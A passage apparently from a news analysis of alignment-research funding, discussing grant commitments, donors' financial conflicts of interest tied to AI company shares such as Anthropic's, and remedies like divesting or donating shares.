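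A collapse in AI share prices might reduce the need for alignment research if it happened because the technology had stopped improving. If borrowing had become too expensive instead, the most capable models would still be in use, but there would be less money to study them. Multi-year grants offer some protection. Coefficient recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and Resolution already has a commitment of $108 million.

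Donors' incentives are harder to deal with. A donor whose wealth is in Anthropic shares could lose a lot of money if the laboratory found a serious flaw in Claude. The laboratory's director might therefore choose a subject less likely to hurt the donor, even without being asked. Company funding creates the same risk for the Alignment Project.

Funders have begun to address their financial conflicts of interest. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that when it invests in AI companies, it will normally donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its AI policy work free of financial interest. The Astralis Foundation goes further and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. It expected to raise about $100 million in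 2026, a tenth of what Coefficient planned to commit.

Few funders could copy Astralis without giving up most of the new money. A simpler remedy would be for donors to sell the shares they have set aside for charity as soon as they can and invest the proceeds in something unrelated to AI. The value of the money would then no longer depend on the companies' performance, although the donors might still feel loyal to their old employer.

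This matters for Resolution because it expects people newly rich from AI to help pay for alignment research, and its larger ambitions would cost at least $1 billion. Its founders stayed outside the companies partly because they "might need to yell". They may one day have to seek money from some of Anthropic's shareholders after telling them that the company's methods won't work.
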